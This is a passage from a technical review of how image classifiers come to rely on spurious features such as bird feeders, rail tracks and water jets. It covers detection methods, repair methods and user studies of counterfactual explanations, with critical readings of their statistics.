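Neuhaus and colleagues applied the first test to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but they needed suspects before they could test any. To find them, they split each class's logit into parts. Let $\psi_k(x)$ be the list of the contributions $w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$ that the penultimate activations of image $x$ make to the logit of class $k$, and $\bar\psi_k$ its average over the training pictures of class $k$. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most, then gives perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of length 1. Component $l$ adds

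$$\alpha_l(x)=(\mathbf{1}\cdot v_l)\,\big(v_l\cdot(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k)\big)$$

to the logit, where $\mathbf{1}\cdot v_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. Nothing gets lost in the split, because the components and a constant add up to the logit exactly:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l(x)+\mathbf{1}\cdot\bar\psi_k+b_k .$$

This "neural PCA" treats one class at a time, which helps it find features such as feeders. About 15 per cent of the hummingbird training pictures show a feeder and another 15 per cent show part of one, so feeders are one of the main differences among these pictures. The earlier search behind *Salient ImageNet* ranked single activations by their average contribution to the class. It missed the feeder because the top activations for "hummingbird" all picked out much the same pictures.

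The rest of the search went as follows.

1. For each class, take the 128 components with the greatest variance, out of 2,048. For each one, start from a plain grey image and change it, within a fixed budget, to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible.
2. Keep the ten components whose images the network assigns to the class with the most confidence.
3. Show a person each of these images, the five training pictures with the highest $\alpha_l$, and heatmaps for all six.
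4. Have a second person check every component that the first one marked as spurious.

The first step requires a network trained to resist adversarial changes, since an ordinary one would turn the grey image into meaningless noise. For one hummingbird component, the grey image turned into a feeder with no bird. The labeller marked a component as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class's object, all five training pictures contained that thing, and the heatmaps highlighted it rather than the object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The first labeller marked 337 components, and the second check confirmed 322 of them, in 233 classes. Nobody rechecked the components the first labeller had not marked, so the true number may be higher.

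Up to this point, the feeder was only a suspected spurious feature. To test such suspicions, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs of OpenImages, a separate collection, by $\alpha_l$. From the top of the list, they kept photographs that did not contain the class object but that the robust network and three ordinary networks all assigned to the class. They found 77 such photographs for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car", where the spurious feature is graffiti. These photographs are unaltered, unlike pictures with a pasted tag or a masked object, so editing artefacts cannot explain the result.

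Real photographs, though, differ from hummingbird pictures in many ways at once. Many of the 77 show red flowers, partly because OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders, and the researchers had to look for feeders on Flickr. The feeders themselves have parts that imitate flowers. The photographs show that something other than the bird can produce the answer, but it would take an edit to find out whether that is the feeder's shape or its red petals.

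### The empty feeder and the bees

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two ways a spurious feature does harm. In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier assigns the class to pictures that contain only the feature, as when it labels an empty feeder "hummingbird". In a *spurious shared feature*, two classes share the feature but it appears more often with one of them, and the classifier assigns that class to pictures of the other. For example, jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains but are more common in the fireboat pictures, so the network mistakes many fountains for fireboats.

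The feeder causes both failures. Some photographs show bees sitting on a feeder, and the networks classify them as "hummingbird" even though "bee" is one of ImageNet's classes.

The bees labelled "hummingbird" are stronger evidence of reliance on the feeder than the empty feeder is. ImageNet has no class for feeders, so a classifier shown an empty one has to give a wrong answer, and "hummingbird" may only be the least bad of a thousand. It does have a class for bees, but the feeder outweighed them. A developer would also notice this kind of failure more easily. Fountains labelled "fireboat", for example, appear among the errors on an ordinary test set, where the methods of the previous section can find them. Class extensions like the empty feeder don't appear among those errors.

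To compare classifiers, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features and named the collection Spurious ImageNet. For each photograph, two people had to agree that the feature was present and the object absent, and at least two of the same four networks had to predict the object's class. The score is an AUC. For the feeder, it is the chance that a classifier gives "hummingbird" a higher probability for a random test picture of that class than for a random feeder photograph from the collection. A classifier has to choose some class for an empty feeder, but choosing "hummingbird" with low probability does little harm to its score. A classifier that ignored feeders should score close to 1.

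In 2023 the robust network averaged 0.630 over the 100 features, so the photograph without the object scored higher in more than a third of comparisons. ConvNeXt-L, an ordinary network trained only on the 1,000 classes, scored 0.803. The same design scored 0.910 after first training on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection in which some of the spurious features, including bird feeders and flags, are classes. BEiT-L, also trained this way, scored 0.921, and networks trained on much larger collections did no better. Flagpoles (recognised by the US flag) and bookshops (recognised by the shopfront) remained a problem for all these networks.

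These figures are dated, and their absolute values were never very informative. The photographs are in the collection because networks of the time got them wrong, so the scores exaggerate how often a typical photograph of a feeder would mislead a classifier. The scores also put the robust network at the greatest disadvantage, because its own ranking supplied the candidates. Comparing the other networks with each other is more useful.

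### An agent that proposes and tests features

Neural PCA needs the network's weights and training pictures, but the method in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) needs only the scores the network gives to pictures. It replaces the human investigator with a language model agent, which writes short programs that can score a picture, retrieve the highest-scoring pictures from a fixed collection, generate a picture from a description, edit an existing picture, or summarise what several pictures have in common.

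The agent first proposes a feature, runs experiments and revises its proposal until it settles on a conclusion. In one example, it concluded that a system for recognising teddy bears responded most strongly to bears in educational settings. It then tests the conclusion on new pictures. A separate copy of the language model writes descriptions for two sets of pictures, both containing teddy bears but only one with an educational setting, and an image generator draws them. If the two sets' average scores are too close, the agent receives the pictures and scores and starts again. Here it noticed that pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so it tried a different explanation in the next round. The agent may take up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

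To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 recognition systems that each depend on a known attribute. The attributes are of 18 types, such as colour, material, background and the sex of the person in the picture. Each system combines an object detector with a detector for the chosen attribute, and lowers the object's score when the attribute is missing. The agent's conclusions generally predicted the systems' scores better with each round, and clearly better than those of agents without the second stage. When applied to existing models, the agent reported that CLIP recognises teachers by the classroom behind them and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

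The benchmark is easier than the real problem. Each of its systems follows one rule that can be stated in a sentence, while a trained network may use a dozen features that interact. The second stage also compares two sets of different pictures, and the image generator fills in whatever the description leaves out. For example, it may draw teachers in a classroom pointing at a board, but draw teachers in a park who look like anyone else. To show that the classroom itself matters, a developer would have to replace it in the same picture and leave the person unchanged. Even then, it isn't obvious that the classroom is a spurious feature, since people would often struggle to recognise a teacher without one. Relying on a crosswalk to detect pedestrians is a clearer fault, because a car has to detect them away from crosswalks too.

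If no conclusion passes the test within ten rounds, the agent returns the best one it has, so a developer should check whether the reported feature actually passed.

### Rail tracks and freight cars

The second kind of proof, changing the feature while the object stays, needs an editing method that changes one thing at a time. Bender and colleagues (2026) used DiDAE, which moves an image along a single direction of a dictionary, to search for spurious features in a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The classifier was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs with no planted features. The dictionary was the public one for CLIP and had not been fitted to this classifier, which uses features from a different foundation model, DINOv3.

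To find candidate directions in the dictionary, DiDAE approximates the classifier's score as a weighted sum of the dictionary's coefficients. It uses lasso, a form of regression that sets most of the weights to exactly zero, and keeps the directions with non-zero weights. The usual method is to look at the most active directions, but for these photographs that gave a direction for "trains", which doesn't help distinguish one kind of railway car from another. DiDAE then edits the pictures along each candidate direction and ranks the candidates by verified flips, which are edits that changed both the real classifier's answer and the intended feature.

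Only four directions had any verified flips. The first, which an automatic labelling method had named "bin", actually changed the body of the car, a core feature. Rail tracks came second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti third. Neuhaus and colleagues had not reported the tracks, but they had already found graffiti using a quite different method, which makes the ranking more believable.

The edited pictures were more informative than the names. Moving along "tracks" produced a view straight down a receding line, often with no car left in it, and the classifier labelled the empty line "freight car". This resembles the empty feeder result, but it is weaker evidence because the classifier has only two labels and must give one of them even to an empty track. Many of the edits also redrew the whole scene, so the viewpoint or the missing car may have caused a flip, rather than the rails. The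 40 flips are strong grounds for suspecting the tracks, but a repair can test the suspicion further.

### Retraining on the edits

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use counterfactuals as new training pictures in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs a teacher who can correctly label the edited pictures.

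1. Generate a counterfactual for each training picture, so that the classifier's answer changes from, say, "smiling" to "serious".
2. Ask the teacher whether the correct label has changed as well. If the mouth is now serious, the edit is a *true* counterfactual. If the person is still smiling and only a copyright tag has faded, it is a *false* one.
3. Add each false counterfactual to the training pictures with its original label, here "smiling".
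4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set, and repeat if necessary.

A false counterfactual is a picture in which the spurious feature and the label disagree, which is the kind of picture the training set lacks. Adding false counterfactuals can therefore fill even an empty minority group. The 2025 paper's text describes adding true counterfactuals with their new label, but its algorithm leaves them out. The later studies also leave them out, because most would belong to groups that are already large.

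To measure a repair, the researchers divide the test pictures into four groups, one for each combination of class and spurious feature, and average the four accuracies with equal weight. If $A$ is this average group accuracy, then

$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{1-A_{\text{before}}} .$$

The gain is the share of the classifier's error that the repair removes. It is 100 per cent if the repaired classifier makes no errors and negative if the repair increases the error.

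For the freight cars, Bender acted as teacher and judged each direction once, from pairs of pictures before and after the edit. One round of CFKD on the rail tracks raised average group accuracy from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. The error before the repair was 3.6 points and the repair removed 0.8 of them, so the gain is $0.8/3.6$, or 22 per cent. (The paper gives 21.6, presumably from unrounded accuracies.)

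The reduction of the error by a fifth is based on very few pictures. Among the photographs with tracks, the original classifier had misclassified one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars. Correcting that one freight car would add 3.6 points to its group's accuracy and 0.9 to the average, slightly more than the whole improvement. The freight-car case shows that the procedure works from end to end on natural data, but it is weak evidence that tracks mislead this classifier.

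The classifier for fireboats and lifeboats gives firmer evidence. When trained on the original photographs, it was right at least 99.6 per cent of the time, which left almost nothing to repair. Bender and colleagues therefore used the version described earlier, whose training pictures link water jets to fireboats. DiDAE ranked the water jet first without any hint. One round of CFKD on the directions marked as spurious then raised average group accuracy from 95.5 to 98.1 per cent, a gain of 58 (the percentage of the error removed). Accuracy improved most on pictures without a jet, where it rose from 93.4 to 98.1 per cent, compared with a rise from 98.8 to 99.3 per cent on pictures with one.

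### How much the editing method matters

The same 2026 study measured the gain from one round of CFKD with edits from several methods. The training pictures were the grey squares, blond faces and tissue samples from the benchmark described earlier. The tissue set contained no minority pictures.

| Gain, in per cent | Grey squares | Blond faces | Tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 90.6 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
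| DiDAE | 77.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| FastDiME | 66.3 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| DiME | 69.1 | 16.0 | −3.9 |

Bender and colleagues designed SCE to follow a smoothed copy of the classifier and to lock features it has already changed. SCE does best when the two features occupy separate parts of the picture, as on the squares. DiDAE leads on the photographs. It also leads on tissue, but that lead is uncertain because DiDAE's gain there varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE was run only once.

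Gains can also vary greatly between studies. In the 2025 paper, edits from DiME left accuracy on the squares task at 51.1 per cent, a gain of zero, but a study a year later reported a gain of 69.1. SCE was more consistent on that task. In the 2025 paper, it raised accuracy from 51.1 to 94.5 per cent, a gain of 89.

Nearly all of these results come from an "oracle" teacher, a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. The oracle makes large experiments possible, but a developer who had such data could train on it directly. In practice a person would have to judge each of the 1,000 edits used per repair. With DiDAE, the teacher can instead judge each direction once, from a collage of examples. On the squares the gain was about the same (80.1, compared with 79.2 for the oracle in the same run). On the blond faces it fell from 32.7 to 20.9, because the directions were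 less clean and judging a whole direction at once meant accepting or rejecting good and bad edits together.

### Comparison with methods that need group labels

Among established repairs, Group DRO trains the network with extra weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final linear step, on equal numbers of pictures from every group. RR-ClArC finds the direction of the spurious feature in the network's activations and penalises the network for responding to it. All three require knowing which pictures contain the spurious feature, so someone must already have identified it. CFKD doesn't require this, because the teacher judges only whether the class has changed.

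Delzer and Bender compared these methods on the nine biased classifiers from the previous section, and gave the three competing methods correct group labels. In the "symmetric" sets, the spurious feature matches the label in 98 per cent of each class. In the "asymmetric" sets, it appears in half of one class and almost none of the other. The follicle images are microscope pictures of rat ovaries from a real toxicity test. The number of cell layers determines a follicle's stage, but more advanced follicles also tend to be larger, and the classifier had learned to classify them by size. The table shows average group accuracy in per cent.

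| Pictures | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling faces with tag, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiling faces with tag, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond faces, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
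| Blond faces, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Tissue samples, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tissue samples, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD comes first in six of the nine rows and beats both Group DRO and DFR in eight. The exception is the asymmetric tissue set, where average accuracy did not improve and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Its lead over DFR on the follicles is too small to be meaningful, because the smallest group in that test set has about a dozen pictures and a single picture can change the score by about two points.

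DFR was unlikely to do well in most of these tests. Its inventors recommend retraining on pictures that the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender had none to spare, so in every dataset except the follicles they reused 32 training pictures, eight from each group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. With the follicles, DFR had 372 pictures, the network classified 81.6 per cent of them correctly, and DFR came second.

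The comparison also isn't independent, although the paper is presented as a reproducibility study. Delzer and Bender had both worked on the 2025 CFKD paper, and CFKD's scores are identical in all five settings that the two studies share. The competing methods received perfect group labels, which the 2025 paper suggests put CFKD at a disadvantage, but CFKD's oracle teacher had been trained on balanced data that those methods did not have. It is hard to say which advantage is worth more, and a fair test would use a human teacher.

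In practice, the competing methods would seldom have perfect labels. When Delzer and Bender took the labels from SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, they got usable ones in only five of the nine settings. With those labels, DFR's score on the follicles dropped from 82.7 to 76.1 per cent, and Group DRO's from 79.2 to 73.5.

### Cutting the contribution without retraining

SpuFix, the remedy that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, involves no teacher, no new pictures and no training. Since neural PCA splits a logit into components that add up, a developer can subtract the ones marked as spurious. If $\mathcal{S}_k$ is the set of spurious components of class $k$, the corrected logit is

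$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\in\mathcal{S}_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}.$$

SpuFix removes only positive contributions. Suppose an image of an empty feeder has a logit of 11 for "hummingbird", and the feeder component contributes 4 of that. The next-highest class has a logit of 9. SpuFix lowers the hummingbird logit to 7, so the prediction changes to the other class. For an image of a real hummingbird at a feeder, the logit might drop from 16 to 12 and still be the highest.

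The components come from one robust network, but SpuFix can transfer them to others. For each spurious component, it finds the direction in the other network's contributions that correlates most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the class's training images, and removes that direction instead.

| Network | Spurious ImageNet score, before → after | ImageNet accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 → 0.763 | 57.4% → 56.8% |
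| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 → 0.819 | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 → 0.907 | 87.1% → 87.1% |
| BEiT-L, trained first on ImageNet-21k | 0.921 → 0.927 | 88.6% → 88.6% |

The improvement is large for the robust network, in which the researchers found the components, and modest for the others. Measured by gain, SpuFix closes 36 per cent of the robust network's gap to a perfect score, but only 8 per cent of BEiT-L's. The robust network loses a little accuracy, but part of that loss arguably shouldn't count against SpuFix. In pictures of the classes "balance beam" and "puck", cropping often removes the object, and the network had been classifying those pictures correctly from the surroundings.

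SpuFix and CFKD suit different situations. SpuFix can be applied to hundreds of features at once, and it changes only the scores of the affected classes. But it can't make a network use a core feature it has neglected, and it misses any part of the spurious feature that lies in other directions. Bender and colleagues saw this second limitation in a related experiment, where they removed the spurious direction entirely from a foundation model's representation and retrained the linear classifier on what was left. The gain was 53.4 per cent on the squares and 22.6 on the blond faces, while CFKD achieved 84.7 and 70.6 with the same kind of classifier. Their explanation is that foundation models spread a concept over several overlapping directions, so removing one leaves the others for the classifier to use.

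### Why a successful repair supports the explanation

Retraining can test an explanation such as "this classifier relies on water jets." If the explanation is right, training on pictures that break the link between jets and fireboats should improve the classifier, mostly on pictures where relying on the jet would cause errors. If the edits had only exploited quirks of the network, they would contain no information about jets, and retraining on them should not help with real photographs. The fireboat results fit the explanation well, since accuracy rose by 4.7 points on pictures without a jet and by half a point on pictures with one.

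More training pictures can improve a classifier for other reasons, so this argument needs controls. Bender and colleagues tried a teacher who kept or discarded edits at random. On a version of the squares with a weaker correlation, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, whereas the oracle, a human teacher and a rule based on the position of the square all improved the classifier. This shows that wrong labels do harm, but extra pictures with harmless labels might still have helped. Another comparison covers that possibility. The same diffusion model altered training pictures without regard to the classifier's decisions, and accuracy on the symmetric squares rose only from 51.1 to 54.9 per cent, compared with 94.5 per cent for CFKD. Accuracy did not rise at all on three of the five datasets.

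Two other results show why the gain alone isn't enough to confirm an explanation. CFKD also improved classifiers whose training data had no planted correlation. Bender and colleagues attribute this to other, unknown spurious features, but an oracle with better training data could improve a classifier without exposing any particular fault. In the 2026 study, DiME achieved its gain of 69.1 on the squares even though it produced a flip that carried over to a copy of the classifier for only 8 per cent of the pictures, counting the more confident of its two attempts at each. A few good edits among many bad ones seem to be enough on a simple task. The breakdown by group is therefore more informative than the average, because it shows whether the classifier improved where the explanation implies it should.

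A developer can also generate new counterfactuals for the repaired classifier. In the examples from the 2025 study, the edits changed the copyright tag before the repair and the mouth after it. Edits that had enlarged or shrunk a follicle altered the cells inside it after the repair. CFKD measures the share of counterfactuals on validation pictures that the teacher accepts as true, and uses it to decide when to stop. This measure needs no group labels and, unlike validation accuracy, does not reward reliance on the spurious correlation. However, it depends on the same teacher who supervised the repair, so a teacher who mistakes a spurious feature for a core one will approve the faulty edits both during the repair and when checking it.

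## Testing whether people learn from the edits

An edited picture is useful only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. A developer who sees the shaft of a boot disappear may correctly infer that the classifier uses the shaft, but another may notice a faint change in the background and wrongly infer that the classifier uses that too. Few researchers have checked what people conclude from such edits. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) report that there are over 100 counterfactual methods and that about 7 per cent have been tested on users. They also asked people to make their own counterfactuals for misclassified images, and these differed from machine-generated ones.

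User studies usually test learning in one of two ways. In a prediction task, people predict the classifier's output for a given image. In a feature judgement, they state which features it uses. Someone can do well at one and badly at the other. A person may know that the shaft matters and still mispredict the output for a borderline shoe, or may predict outputs correctly from some other clue without knowing which features the classifier uses.

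### An invented forgery detector

The first test of alterfactuals used the imaginary AI described earlier, which judges documents by their word count, parchment colour and year. In that 2022 study, Mertes and colleagues recruited 113 people through Amazon's crowdworking site and paid them 5 dollars, plus 50 cents for each correct prediction. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals or both. After four practice documents, each participant predicted the AI's verdict on eight more. Those in the explanation groups could click a button to see the explanation. All participants then rated how strongly they agreed that each of the three features mattered.

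One sample document, dated 150 BC, had 40 words on dark parchment, and the AI classified it as forged. The counterfactual raised the word count to 51. The alterfactual kept the word count at 40 but changed the parchment to light and the year to AD 200.

People who saw alterfactuals were better at judging the features than every other group. The effect size $d$ (the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.89 compared with counterfactuals and 0.82 compared with no explanation, and values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large. The groups did not differ significantly in their predictions. The paper reports a p-value of .217 for predictions, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about .054, just above the usual threshold of .05.

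Almost all of the gain came from the parchment, which matters only for some documents ($d=1.80$ compared with counterfactuals). The groups did not differ significantly on the year, the one feature that never matters. This is odd for an explanation designed to reveal irrelevant features. The sample document suggests a reason. The edit presented as its alterfactual changes the parchment, which keeps the verdict but moves the document from 11 words short of "authentic" to 111 words short. The edit is therefore not an alterfactual by the paper's own definition. If other edits left the parchment unchanged in documents where changing it would have altered the verdict, participants could compare the two kinds of edit and learn that the parchment sometimes matters.

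The groups were also less comparable than random assignment would suggest, because Mertes and colleagues moved everyone who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations. The printed statistics reveal how many people this involved. For two groups of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$,

$$t=d\,\sqrt{\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}},$$

and the test of satisfaction covered only 45 people in the three explanation groups together. Solving for the group sizes gives about 15 people with alterfactuals, 19 with counterfactuals, 11 with both and 68 with neither, although random assignment should have put about 28 in each. Some 40 people had apparently ignored the explanations, and they were probably less careful in general. The comparison with the no-explanation group therefore favours the explanations. The comparison between alterfactuals and counterfactuals is fairer, since everyone in it had opened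 at least one explanation, but it rests on about 34 people.

### Boots and sneakers

Two years later, Mertes and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real classifier and with edits from their GAN. They recruited 131 people aged 18 to 29 at a university and assigned 32 or 33 to each of the same four conditions. Participants who saw both kinds of edit moved a slider left to turn the shoe into its counterfactual and right to turn it into its alterfactual.

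Each participant predicted the classifier's answer for eight shoes, four of which it had misclassified. A random set of shoes would have tested very little, because the classifier is right 96.7 per cent of the time and anyone who can tell a boot from a sneaker would predict its answers nearly perfectly. With four errors out of eight, always predicting the correct label scores only 50 per cent. After each prediction, participants learned the correct label and the classifier's answer. At the end, they rated the relevance of four features: the presence of a shaft, its width, the presence of a raised heel, and the shoe's colour and pattern.

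This time the alterfactuals improved the predictions but not the feature judgements. The table lists the significant result of each study. A positive number means the first group did better.

| Comparison | Forgery study: judging features | Shoe study: predicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alterfactuals against no explanation | 0.82 (p = .005) | 0.79 (p = .002) |
| Alterfactuals against counterfactuals | 0.89 (p = .011) | 0.51 (p = .042) |
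| Both against alterfactuals | −1.24 (p = .002) | 0.18 (p = .478) |
| Both against counterfactuals | Not reported | 0.69 (p = .006) |
| Both against no explanation | Not reported | 0.97 (p < .001) |
| Counterfactuals against no explanation | Not reported | 0.28 (p = .258) |

Comparing four groups in pairs takes six tests, and each extra test raises the chance of a false positive. A strict correction divides the .05 threshold by six, to .0083. The advantage of alterfactuals over counterfactuals is not significant at that threshold, but the advantage of both together over counterfactuals is. The study therefore supports adding alterfactuals to counterfactuals more firmly than replacing counterfactuals with alterfactuals, though counterfactuals alone did not clearly help.

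Feature judgements were about equally good in all four groups (p = .455), and scoring the relevant and irrelevant features separately made no difference. Satisfaction did not differ either (p = .713), and the three explanation groups averaged between 3.54 and 3.65 on a five-point scale, so people who had learned more from the edits did not notice that they had.

### Why the two studies disagree

Mertes and colleagues suggest that people already knew what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker. The group without explanations did very well on the feature questions, which left the other groups little room to do better. The forgery study had avoided this problem on purpose, since hardly anyone has expectations about how to recognize a forged parchment. The answer key may also be wrong, since it rests partly on two scoring methods, LIME and SHAP. If the width of the shaft does affect this classifier,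 participants who noticed this would have lost marks for a correct answer.

Both points explain why feature judgements did not improve, but not why predictions did. Mertes and colleagues add that knowing which features matter in general does not necessarily help with the cases a classifier gets wrong, but this does not explain what people learned about those cases from the alterfactuals.

The alterfactual may give the answer away, a possibility the paper does not discuss. The GAN's discriminator pushes the alterfactual of a misclassified sneaker towards a realistic ankle boot. Participants also knew from the instructions that the classifier gives the alterfactual the same answer as the original. So they could move the slider to the right, see a boot and answer "ankle boot" without knowing what had misled the classifier. They would soon have learned from the feedback after each shoe that this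 works.

A counterfactual contains the same clue, but the clue is harder to use because the shoe changes very little and the viewer has to reverse the answer, since the classifier puts the edited shoe in the other class. In the forgery study there was nothing to recognise, because a row of altered numbers does not look forged or authentic. This would explain why predictions improved for shoes but not clearly for documents, and why feature judgements for shoes did not improve.

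This explanation is an inference, and the published figures are not detailed enough to confirm it or rule it out. If it is right, the benefit should appear mostly on the four misclassified shoes, but Mertes and colleagues report only the average accuracy over all eight. A new experiment could test this explanation directly by having people study the edits and then predict the classifier's answers for other shoes, shown without edits.

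### Finding planted features in abstract animals

Sixt and colleagues avoided both uncertainty about the correct answers and the influence of prior knowledge by using Two4Two, their generator of abstract animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Participants had no prior expectations about these animals, and the researchers had measured how much each attribute affected their network. They asked people whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The position of the legs, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were relevant, while the background and the posture were not. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

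They also chose a more demanding baseline than no explanation. It was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's score from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other. Making the grid requires only a set of pictures and the network's outputs, not a generator. In a preliminary study with 50 people, only 49 per cent of the participants who passed the quality checks recognised that colour mattered, so the grid left room for improvement.

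The main study compared this grid with two other displays. One showed rows of counterfactuals from the invertible network. The other used rows of example pictures, with the relevant regions highlighted, to show concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network. The researchers assigned 80 people to each display and had specified their main tests before collecting data. Everyone watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests.

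| Correct answers, in per cent | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position (relevant) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, the counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the grid (p = .441). They made people better at recognising that the legs and colour mattered, but worse at recognising that the background was irrelevant. These three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, although the researchers had not planned the comparisons for single attributes.

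The written answers explain why some people wrongly thought the background was relevant. The counterfactuals changed it very slightly. A second network, trained to read the attributes from an image, measured an average change of 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.662 for the legs and 0.440 for the colour. Of the 21 people who mentioned the background change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and 9 thought the change was too small to matter. Methods that redraw the scene with a separate generator are likely to mislead more people. An alterfactual that changed the background from red to blue without changing the score might have corrected the mistake, but the study did not include one.

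People who missed that colour was relevant often expected a rule without exceptions. One ruled out colour because there were blue animals of both kinds. Others thought in terms of tendencies and coped better with the contradictory pictures.

People shown the concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute. Colour, block shape and posture all occupy the same part of the picture, so viewers cannot tell from a highlighted animal which of them the network used. Many participants also expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and by itself. When the highlight covered the whole animal instead of just the legs, they took this as evidence that the legs were irrelevant.

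The exclusions may have made the counterfactuals look slightly better than they were. After the study, two annotators removed 48 of the 240 participants because their written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding. They removed 18 from the counterfactual group and 9 from the grid group. If counterfactuals are harder to understand, the results leave out some of the people they confused.

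### When nobody knows what to look for

Participants in the Two4Two study had a list of five attributes to consider, but a developer usually has no such list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how much this matters in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They tested heatmaps, concept scores (which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has chosen) and rankings of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. They used edited images to establish the ground truth, not as explanations. They planted a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class, then added the same feature to pictures that the trained classifier had put in other classes. A classifier counted as spurious if more than 85 per cent of these pictures switched to the class with the planted feature, and as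 normal if fewer than 10 per cent did.

Their first tests involved no people. On hand X-rays with the tag, heatmaps of the spurious classifier resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with a structural similarity between 0.65 and 0.81 depending on the method. For the blurred background, the similarity was at most 0.21. Heatmaps of a normal classifier, which ignores the tag, also resembled the ideal map for the tag when the X-rays were tagged, with a similarity between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a classifier relies on it until someone removes the tag and checks whether the classifier's answer changes.

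The task is harder when a developer has only pictures without the tag. On these pictures, three of the four heatmap methods produced rather different maps for the spurious and the normal classifier, with a similarity below 0.4. That difference helps little if the developer has only one classifier, because there are no other maps to compare with.

In the second part, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings for the normal classifier first, then the spurious one.

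| Explanation | Not warned: normal / spurious | Warned: normal / spurious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

The spurious classifier's median rating fell below the middle of the scale only among people who had received both a warning and concept scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the feature is unknown. Even without a warning, though, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the median rating of the spurious classifier by a point and left that of the normal one unchanged, so they seem to have made people somewhat suspicious. A deployment rating is also an indirect measure of whether people detected the spurious feature. In pilot studies for Two4Two, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a model fit for deployment even when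 they knew it was biased.

Interactive tools may give people a better chance of finding a model's faults. Balayn et al. (2022) found that many kinds of explanation helped people do this, especially within an interactive interface. But some participants identified the wrong faults because they read the explanations as confirming what they already suspected.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations do contain the information, even if people can't see it. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier that receives an explanation and decides whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. Its best achievable loss, measured in bits, is

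$$\ell = 1-D_{\text{JS}},$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. This is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Because trained classifiers rarely come close to that ideal, the published score is simply the classifier's accuracy, and 50 per cent means that it found no information.

For each planted feature, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple pictures of shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. When the explanations were heatmaps, the classifier identified the spurious models with 72 to 83 per cent accuracy on one set of shapes and 99 to 100 per cent on the other. On the second set, it was almost as accurate for pictures that neither contained the planted feature nor belonged to the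 affected class, although those heatmaps showed no obvious sign of a problem to a person.

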